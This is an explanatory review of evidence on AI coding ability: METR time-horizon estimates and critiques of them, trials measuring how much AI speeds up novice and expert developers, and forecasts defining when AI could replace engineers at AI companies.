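With so few tasks, a handful of results can move a horizon by hours. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon without the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this excluded a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is just very good at improving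 a measurable score. That would fit Anthropic's finding that its models are far better than skilled researchers at speeding up code.

Results on very short tasks also affect the horizon, and failing some of them can raise it. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to nine. Its rare failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and with hardly any very long tasks to constrain the other end, the flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

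METR's estimates of task length are also rough. It calculates that 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely than others to be too high, and correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, although METR is very unsure of the size of the effect. But some hard tasks appear shorter than they are, because METR leaves out people who fail, who might have needed far longer.

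In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question whether the time a task takes people measures its difficulty for AI. They used METR's results to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared that with how long it took people. For most lengths, difficulty rose steadily with time, but between about two and 30 minutes it hardly rose. An agent whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both have improved tenfold on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curve relating human time to AI difficulty predicted results on tasks not used to fit it more accurately than METR's did, by every measure they tried.

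They don't dispute the overall growth. When they rated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the ratings rose almost exactly as METR's horizons do. So METR's data give good evidence that AI improved quickly and steadily at this kind of task, but much weaker evidence that a particular model could do 12 hours of a person's work.

Another objection, in *How to game the METR plot*, is that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, mostly in computer security and machine learning, and that AI companies train their models heavily in both. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues partly agree, noting that a program scores every task, none involves working with anyone else, and single mistakes rarely do much damage. They rated the tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment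 or a scarce resource, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, but improved just as fast on them as on tidier ones. Even the messier tasks were tidier than typical workplace tasks, and the people who maintain a codebase might still reject a change that passes automatic scoring.

### Whose hours they are

The people METR timed were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or computer security, with about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues think they are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. They were also new to each task, and METR compares them with a new hire or a freelance contractor. It says top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. The horizon therefore compares AI with people who are probably more skilled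 than the median developer but know the code much less well than an expert developer would.

To find out how much that knowledge matters, Kwa and colleagues took several issues from one of METR's own codebases. The maintainers, who look after that code, had resolved them in the course of their normal work. Contractors then attempted four of them:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
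| Repair a missing-file error in a plotting step | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 93 minutes |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 88 minutes |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and their work on the statistical procedure still needed changes before the maintainers could merge it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 succeeded about as often as expected from the contractors' times, and less often than expected from the maintainers' times. None of the three managed to write the comments in about 30 attempts. The models knew the tools, which the contractors often had to look up, but had trouble working in a real codebase with a lot of surrounding code.

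In all four cases, the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer, whether the maintainer had needed five minutes or 20. That looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the codebase than like working many times more slowly. If it were fixed, a contractor would need only nine or ten hours for a maintainer's eight-hour task. The extra time probably grows somewhat with the length of the task, since a longer task involves more of the codebase, but four short tasks aren't enough to show how much. Dividing AI's time horizons by 5 or 18 to compare it with an expert who knows the code would therefore probably give too low a figure. For Opus 4.6, the result would be between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. METR also designed its main tasks to need little background knowledge, so familiarity would save an expert less time on them than it did here.

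The choice of human for comparison affects how fast the horizon appears to grow, as well as how long it is. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days, twice as fast as on METR's own tasks over a similar period. The SWE-bench Verified task lengths were estimates of how long an engineer would take after already spending a few hours with the codebase. Such an engineer would need much less time than a newcomer for the easiest repairs, so the weaker models get shorter horizons and the later growth looks faster.

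The contractors' own success rates are no better as a benchmark. Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' 50% horizon in the same way as the models' and got about an hour and a half, although METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues regard this figure as artificially low, because the pay scheme rewarded people for making a quick guess or giving up on a hard task and moving to the next. It therefore doesn't show that an AI with a 12-hour horizon is eight times better than a professional. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* looks instead for the task length at which people start to succeed more often than the AI. On METR's data, Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with people at every length. Nobody has measured how well properly motivated people would do, but if they did twice as well on the longest tasks, they would start to outperform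 Opus 4.5 at a task length of only 36 minutes.

These corrections greatly change the estimate of AI's ability at any given moment, but have less effect on the estimate of when it will reach a given level. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, it grows fivefold in about ten months and 18-fold, the highest estimate of an expert's advantage from knowing the codebase, in about 18 months. This comparison assumes that AI improves as quickly at work that depends on knowing a codebase as it does at METR's self-contained tasks. METR has tested only models from 2024 on its own issues, and they are too old to show whether this is true.

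## 2022 to 2026: studies of how much AI helps novice and expert developers

METR's time horizons describe an AI working alone, but for most of this period developers used AI to help with their own work. Researchers tried to measure how much it helped. The usual measure is uplift, or how many times faster people work with AI than without it, so 1x means no gain. Most studies report it as a percentage, which is easy to misread. A developer who takes 50% less time has an uplift of 2x, but one who finishes 50% more tasks in the same time has an uplift of 1.5x.

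### Early trials

In 2022 GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed. Shortly before its general release, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelancers to write a small web server in JavaScript and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Everyone could see the twelve tests the server had to pass, and faster finishers earned more. Among those who finished, people with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. Copilot users therefore took 55.8% less time, an uplift of about 2.3x, though with so few people the saving could plausibly have been anywhere from 21% to 89%.

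The task suited Copilot well because public code contains many small web servers, and writing one requires no knowledge of an existing codebase. The freelancers had six years' experience on average. The less experienced among them seemed to gain more, but the evidence was borderline.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with a harder task, in which 96 Google engineers were given a complex assignment similar to their usual work. Those with AI took about 21% less time, an uplift of roughly 1.3x, again with a wide margin of error.

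In both trials the researchers chose the task, but *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) looked at ordinary work. It covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. The companies had offered Copilot either to randomly chosen developers or to randomly chosen teams before others. Many ignored the offer, and at Microsoft only 8.5% of those invited had signed up after two weeks. The study compared everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, because developers who are keen to use Copilot may differ from the rest in other ways. It then scaled up the difference to allow for those who never used the tool. For example, if half the invited group uses Copilot and the whole group's output rises by 13%, the users' output must have risen by about 26%.

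The estimated effect was 26% more pull requests per week, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. At Microsoft, where the data included job levels, junior developers completed 40% more pull requests and senior developers 7% more. The gap between recent hires and longer-serving developers was similar. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both fit the pattern in the freelancer trial. A tool that finishes lines of code mostly saves people from looking things up, which senior developers need to do less often.

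### METR's trial of experts in their own code

The early trials left open whether AI helps experts who already know their codebase. METR tested this between February and June 2025 with 16 developers, most of whom had been software engineers for over a decade (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, they had worked on their own open-source project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

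Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, each taking up to two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on it. Fixing the task in advance matters because AI can raise the number of lines or pull requests without getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code. The developers recorded their screens, put the finished work through the project's normal review, and reported their hours, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

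The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (an uplift of 0.84x), with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The simple average time was 34% longer with AI allowed, but those tasks were slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers could tell fairly well which tasks would take long and which would be short, but they thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down. In the Copilot experiment, participants instead underestimated AI's benefit, guessing a gain of 35%, well below the one that Peng and colleagues measured.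 Developers' own estimates of uplift are therefore poor evidence, and they can't be corrected simply by lowering them.

### Why the experts were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using surveys, interviews and 143 hours of labelled screen recordings. They found evidence for five, no clear evidence either way for ten, and evidence against six.

Two of the five concern what the developers already knew. AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they had done before, and less on unfamiliar ones. One developer, who was new to a feature of the version-control system Git, thought AI had saved him three hours on it. The developers also had unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it. An AI that lacks this knowledge works like a capable newcomer and has little to offer someone with five years on the project. Similarly,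 in METR's earlier comparison of maintainers and contractors, contractors spent over an hour on things that maintainers already knew.

The AI also coped badly with large, complicated codebases and was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the code away and starting again by hand.

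The fifth explanation is overconfidence. Developers did not have to use AI and could have stopped, but they didn't notice that it was wasting their time. This may be partly because some found working with AI less tiring, though Becker and colleagues could not establish how much that mattered.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and critics often attribute the slowdown to inexperience with the tools. But developers who had used it were slowed about as much as those who hadn't, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. Several months of practice may or may not have helped. With AI, developers also wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, a difference that could be chance. Some critics argue that developers got more done on each task when they had AI, but those who said their tasks had grown were slowed less than the others.

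The sample is a more serious limit, because sixteen people are too few to establish which of the explanations mattered most, and developers who relied heavily on AI may have declined to join. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could well save a lot of time. Still, this was the only one of these trials to test experts on their own code, and it did not support the belief that AI was already speeding them up.

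### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x |
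| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x |

Both later intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher than measured, because developers kept the work that AI helped with most out of the trial. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

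Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured speedup. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. All nine take 36 hours without AI and 16.4 hours with it, a speedup of 2.2x. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the trial measures a speedup of 1.1x. But 2.2x may overstate the benefit, because without AI the developer might never have done the 20-hour task. Some of METR's participants said that agents had changed which tasks they attempted.

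The tasks that developers did submit show some sign of this bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So developers had some idea of where AI would help, and leaving out such tasks would lower the average. A 12% speedup is still modest, though AI might have helped more with the tasks they held back.

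Agents also make time harder to measure, because a developer who works on one task while an agent runs on another has no obvious way to divide the hour between them. METR says in its progress report that the new data suggest "material acceleration", but in its fuller account it calls them only very weak evidence of how large the change was. The trial makes it fairly likely that experts were no longer losing time by the end of 2025, but it can't distinguish an uplift of 1.1x from one of 2x. Estimates from inside AI companies are higher. For example, Kwa (2026) infers a researcher uplift above 2x from the amount of code Anthropic merges, though others at METR dispute this.

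A later experiment shows that gains still depended on the setting. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) had four programmers of industrial robots work through six kinds of task with and without an agent, on two days eight weeks apart. The agent made them faster only at writing highly repetitive movement routines, and experience with AI helped more than experience with robots. Customer confidentiality ruled out the strongest models, so the company ran a weaker one on its own server. The programmers also worked in a specialised language and checked their robots' movements visually, in a simulation that the agent could not see. With only four participants, the experiment is best read as a case in which a capable agent was of little use, and it provides almost no evidence about the leading models.

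### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI, which researchers can do even when developers refuse to give it up. The study took place at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

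By April 2026 the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate was a gain of 1.46x. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave about 1.14x and 1.18x, and neither was clearly different from no gain. He and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly count some of AI's effect as change that would have happened over time anyway. They may be right, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the method.

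People may also game a target once it is announced. But the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't appear to have split their work into smaller ones. They also did more than add routine maintenance, since the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the number of pull requests as a whole. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The gain grew from about 1.5x three months after a developer first used AI to 2x after nine months. This could mean METR's 30 to 50 hours of practice were too few to show any learning. However, the models also improved over those months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from the effect of practice.

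Unlike the Copilot trials, this study found no clear advantage for juniors. Output rose by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for staff engineers, who are more senior still, but these differences could be due to chance. The estimate for principal engineers was 38%, but there were only 16 of them. Managers gained most, at 86%, probably because many had been writing little code before. Agents carry out whole tasks, so perhaps they help people who know exactly what to ask for as much as people who need help writing code.

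The age of the code mattered more than the developer's seniority. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the gain could have been zero. The newer code also used more modern languages, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, the weak result in older code agrees with METR's result on mature open-source projects.

### From code to finished software

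The company's reviewers couldn't keep up, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, leaving each reviewer with twice as many to check. People reviewed 89% of pull requests at the start and 68% at the end, and the share in which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over some of the reviewing, covering 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, so quality didn't collapse, but that measure would miss code that works but is hard to maintain.

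Review is one of several stages between writing code and having software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through these stages. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone equally active in the same week a year earlier, because a current developer with no visible AI use might be using it privately. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work unattended. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the rise to 140%, and adding unattended agents brought it to 180%. With all three, the gain shrank at every stage:

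| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

A release is a version of the software that developers package for others to use. To produce one, they have to decide what to include, check that the parts work together, and often get someone's approval. If AI does little of this work, writing more code mostly leaves more code waiting to be released.

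Demirer and colleagues express this in a model. Each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with effort at the stage itself. If AI multiplies the incoming work by $A$ and the effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is how strongly the stage's output responds to a small increase in incoming work. At $\theta = 0.5$, 1% more incoming work raises output by about 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily extra incoming work makes up for a shortage of effort. The data fit a $\sigma$ of 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. With $\theta$ at 0.5, doubling the incoming code raises the next stage's output by 21%, while a tenfold increase or even an unlimited supply raises it by 26%. After the first doubling, further improvements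 in code-writing add little output unless the next stage also speeds up.

The model fits the pattern but doesn't prove its cause, because Demirer and colleagues chose $\sigma$ to match the shrinking gains. It also holds effort at the later stages fixed, but a company can automate those stages, as the company in He and colleagues' study did with review. Release counts may also understate the gain, because a team that publishes a new version every month can put twice as much into each one without changing the count.

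Evidence from app stores suggests that counting isn't the only problem. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, sharply in two of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or people take time to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, which many expert developers work on.

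Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains from AI and the most trouble reviewing an agent's work. These are self-reports, with the problems that METR found in them. But if they are accurate, part of a junior developer's gain is offset by extra work for the senior developer who has to review the code.

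### Does programming skill still help?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined whether someone who can't program can direct a coding agent as well as an engineer can. It covered about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude inferred from each transcript the user's occupation, their expertise in the task, and whether they got what they wanted. To count as a "verified success", a session also needed hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit.

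Occupation made little difference to success. People in software jobs reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, and everyone else in 29%. When partial success was included, the rates were 89% and 88%. Managers reached verified success slightly more often than software engineers, perhaps because they are used to giving instructions, or because they are more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success.

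Expertise in the task mattered more. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The relative gap was wider in sessions where something went wrong. Experts recovered to a verified success in 15% of those sessions and novices in 4%, and 19% of the novices' sessions failed with no code written. The agent took about 12 actions for each instruction from an expert, compared with five for a novice.

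Expertise here means knowledge of the task at hand rather than skill at programming. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice when it breaks one, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it, so it makes sense that knowing the problem helped more than knowing the code.

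The link between expertise and success is probably weaker than it appears in these figures. Claude judged both from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went smoothly could make its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type, value and subject, which helps account for differences between tasks but doesn't fix this problem.

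The finding about occupation is also narrower than it sounds. Accountants mostly bring their own problems to Claude Code, and a script that reconciles one company's accounts may never need to fit into a large codebase written by other people. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards or had to repair it. The study is good evidence that people outside software can now get working programs for problems they understand, but it doesn't show that they could replace an expert developer on a large codebase, where they would also need to understand the existing code.

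### Who gained, and when

Randomised trials are stronger evidence than the observational studies because they assign access to AI at random. In the observational studies, developers chose whether to use AI, and keen or productive developers may have chosen differently from the rest.

| Period | Developers | Evidence | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Freelancers, one small task (Peng and colleagues) | Randomised | 2.3x speed |
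| 2022–23 | Junior staff at Microsoft (Cui and colleagues) | Randomised | 1.4x pull requests |
| 2022–23 | Senior staff at Microsoft (Cui and colleagues) | Randomised | 1.07x pull requests, not clearly above 1x |
| Early 2025 | Experts in their own code (Becker and colleagues) | Randomised | 0.84x speed |
| Late 2025 | Experienced open-source developers (METR) | Randomised, with heavy selection | 1.04x to 1.22x speed, probably too low |
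| To April 2026 | Ordinary to staff engineers at one company (He and colleagues) | Observational | 1.3x to 1.4x pull requests |

Junior and median developers probably benefited first, from autocomplete in 2022 and 2023, although the trials are too noisy to be sure that they gained more than senior developers. In early 2025, AI was still slowing down experts who worked in code they knew well, but it had probably stopped doing so by the end of that year. By spring 2026, senior engineers at the company He and colleagues studied seemed to be gaining as much from AI as junior ones, but this evidence is observational, and the company gave its staff unlimited use of AI.

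None of these studies measures top-tier engineers separately. The closest group is the 16 principal engineers in He and colleagues' data, but a count of pull requests is a poor measure of their work because their main job is deciding what others should build.

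## 2025: defining the point at which AI could replace the best engineers

Uplift measures how much AI speeds up an engineer's work, but does not by itself show when a company could do without the engineer. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group needed to define an AI that could replace the best engineers at a leading AI company, and called it the Superhuman Coder.

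### The Superhuman Coder, condition by condition

A Superhuman Coder can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives the full conditions.

The AI must handle every coding task in the company's research, including tasks in any researcher's specialty. Coding here means carrying out experiments, but not deciding which ones are worth running. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first Superhuman Coder to be at least as good as a median researcher at making those decisions, but did not require it.

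On average, the AI must finish these tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, a much stronger baseline than METR's contractors. Only the finishing time counts, so an AI that writes ten times as fast as the engineer and needs a third as many steps would qualify.

The company must also be able to run 30 such agents for every research engineer it employs, using no more than 5% of its computing budget. A company with 200 research engineers would have 6,000 agents. If they could divide the work perfectly, these agents, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer, would do as much as 180,000 copies of that engineer. In practice some steps have to wait for others, so one fast worker is more useful than many slow ones. In a correction from December 2025, Lifland assumes that a 30-fold increase in speed is equivalent to a 900-fold increase in the number of workers. Multiplied by the 30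 agents per engineer, that amounts to 27,000 times as much labour.

An AI could fall far short of this standard and still replace the engineers. A company could save money with an AI that only matched its best engineer, worked at the same speed and cost half as much. Lifland and Jurkovic set the standard so high because they wanted to know when AI research would speed up sharply.

### Amateur or professional?

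*AI 2027* also rated AI's coding ability on a human scale, and at first placed mid-2025 AI at the bottom of the professional range. One author explained that this meant a bad professional, someone who makes a living from programming but is below average.

Some programmers who used AI every day thought even this was too generous. One argued that no AI at the time could handle a median software engineer's usual requests for a team, such as fixing an error reported by the monitoring system, moving a cache from one cloud provider to another or adding a cancellation feature to a product. Each of these, the programmer said, requires knowledge of the existing code, the infrastructure and the business. Others complained that agents lacked "engineering taste". They said agents changed their design choices from one request to the next, wrote new mechanisms when the codebase already had suitable ones,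 left obsolete code in place and guarded against errors that could never happen. A defender replied that the newest models could build small projects on their own and were usually better than junior programmers, though their failures were worse.

The authors accepted much of the criticism and revised their rating to place AI below the professional range until December 2025. Since the rating was for models inside AI companies, they expected the best public models to reach the bottom of the range in early to mid 2026.

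The two sides mostly had different tasks in mind, and a single rating of AI's programming ability can't cover both. A small new project requires only the request and a general knowledge of programming, and AI was already better at that than some professional programmers. In a large, old codebase, using AI could be worse than working without it, as METR was finding with its experts that spring.

### Between passing a benchmark and doing the job

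Lifland and Jurkovic built their main forecast on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, such as making code run faster or adapting a small language model to answer questions. Anyone attempting a task can check their score at any time. The median person scores 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI result in early 2025 was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the best person would average roughly 1.5 in eight hours, and they expected AI to reach that score in about 2026.

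They expected an AI at that level still to need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks. So they listed the gaps between it and a Superhuman Coder, and estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, it would take to close each one. Two forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the same report, made their own estimates. The table gives the medians in months:

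| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Month-long projects that change up to 10,000 lines, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | Change over 20,000 lines, in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | Work from a vague description, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
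| Parallel projects | Work across several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised knowledge | Work on an AI company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Meet the whole definition | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Each row includes the requirements of the rows above it, so the estimates can be summed. The totals are about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. Calendar time would be shorter, because the forecast assumes that AI speeds up research along the way. All the estimates are very uncertain. For example, Lifland's 80% interval for missing feedback runs from under a month to nearly four years.

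FutureSearch was the most optimistic about task length but the most pessimistic about the other gaps. Without the first row, its gaps add up to 62 months, compared with 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. The forecasters therefore largely agreed about how quickly METR's time horizons would grow, but disagreed about how much of an engineer's job the time horizon leaves out. That disagreement is the main reason FutureSearch's median date was 2033, while Lifland's was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

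### Why FutureSearch expected slower progress

Lifland and Jurkovic treated the size of a codebase much like the length of a task. In METR's collection, tasks that take people twice as long involve about twice as many lines of code. Moving to complex codebases means changing twice as many lines in 25 times as much code. They judged this equivalent to a fourfold increase in size, or two doublings. At three months per doubling, this would take six months, which they halved to three because nothing else about the tasks gets harder.

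Schwarz, one of the FutureSearch forecasters, objects in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* that a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase is a different kind of task from a small change, and is too far outside the data to extrapolate to. If AI needs new training methods to make such large changes, developers may first have to produce artificial examples of good ones, which would be slow.

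The largest disagreement was over missing feedback. On RE-Bench, agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs 3.4 times. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting settings and rechecking their score, which is impossible without a score. FutureSearch also expected an AI in a real company to deal with dozens of people whose goals conflict, change and are often unwritten. It would therefore need a good memory and an understanding of the organisation's goals.

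Jurkovic tried to estimate this gap from METR's "messier" tasks. On tasks longer than an hour, the best success rate on messy tasks was about seven months behind the rate on tidier ones, and on shorter tasks it was 15 months behind. Yet he estimated a gap of only three months, because he expected an AI that could already do month-long projects in large codebases to have closed much of it. Lifland similarly argued that an AI that can complete a long project must have learned to work without immediate feedback, since many of the steps provide none. But he also admitted that AI's progress on easily graded tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on real work had been smaller than he expected. Schwarz quotes this admission and agrees.

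Schwarz adds that if a task takes a person six months, developers may need about six months to produce a training example or check an AI's attempt, so they could hardly build an AI that does such tasks much faster than that. This argument is persuasive if AI has to train on whole tasks of that length, but much weaker if skills learned on shorter tasks carry over, as Lifland and Jurkovic expected.

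Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed with Schwarz about how fast the cost of doing a given task falls. If it falls 1,000-fold a year, a 30-fold reduction takes six months. At 50-fold a year it takes ten months, and at tenfold, 18. Lifland and Jurkovic relied on trends near the faster end, while Schwarz expected a rate closer to tenfold. In his December correction, Lifland wrote that he should have reasoned about speed and number of copies instead of speed and price, and that he would then have estimated between nine and 22 months instead of seven. FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months is well inside that range.

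FutureSearch thought the most likely unforeseen problem was communication between agents. Even when people have chosen the project, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, which agent does which part and how to combine the results.

FutureSearch later became less sure of its case. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), it described the bottlenecks as very real but asked whether they would slow development that much, and it moved its forecast a year earlier.

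None of the forecasters allowed more than two and a half months for AI to gain specialised knowledge. Lifland and Jurkovic reasoned that extra training for a company's own tasks doesn't usually take long. That may be true of technical skills, such as using an unusual programming tool, but it is less convincing for the unwritten history of a codebase. METR's trial suggested that AI slowed experts down partly because it lacked this knowledge. Lifland considered METR's finding that contractors were much slower than maintainers, but thought familiarity would matter less on long tasks because there would be time to learn the code.

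### The Automated Coder

In December 2025 the group adopted a new main milestone, the Automated Coder, which AI Futures (2025) defines as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. An AI meets the definition if a present-day company with no human coders, allowed to spend 5% of its computing power on the AI, would make progress as fast as the same company with its human coders and no AI. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) simplifies this to whether the company would rather lose its software engineers or its AI.

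The new definition drops the 30 copies and the 30-fold speed. It also compares the AI with the coding staff as a whole, so the AI can make up for weakness at one task with speed at another.

Suppose a project takes engineers 100 hours without AI, with 80 spent writing and testing code and 20 on design. An AI can write and test the code in 4 hours but needs 80 for the design, so it takes 84 hours working alone. If the company had to give up one or the other, it would give up the engineers, even though they design four times as fast. But if the engineers do the design and the AI does the rest, the project takes only 24 hours. Without the engineers it would take three and a half times as long, so the company would have a strong reason to keep them.

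A company could therefore reach the Automated Coder milestone while its engineers were still very valuable. However, the example assumes that the AI can eventually produce an acceptable design. If the AI can't do some necessary part of the work at all, working faster on the other parts won't make up for it.

Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, uses a stricter test, under which AI research is fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. This test covers choosing the research as well as coding, but the same standard can be applied to the example. The AI working alone would have to finish in under 32 hours. That leaves it less than 28 hours for the design, which takes the engineers 20, so it would have to be nearly as good as they are at the part of the job it does worst.

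One reader of the AI Futures forecasts objected that a company would suffer badly from either loss, and that there is a wide range between layoffs that would be catastrophic and layoffs that have already happened because the engineers weren't worth paying. AI Futures admitted these weaknesses but said every alternative it had considered seemed worse. Another reader proposed waiting until spending on AI approaches spending on engineers' salaries. That spending can be observed, but the test would miss an AI that was both excellent and cheap.

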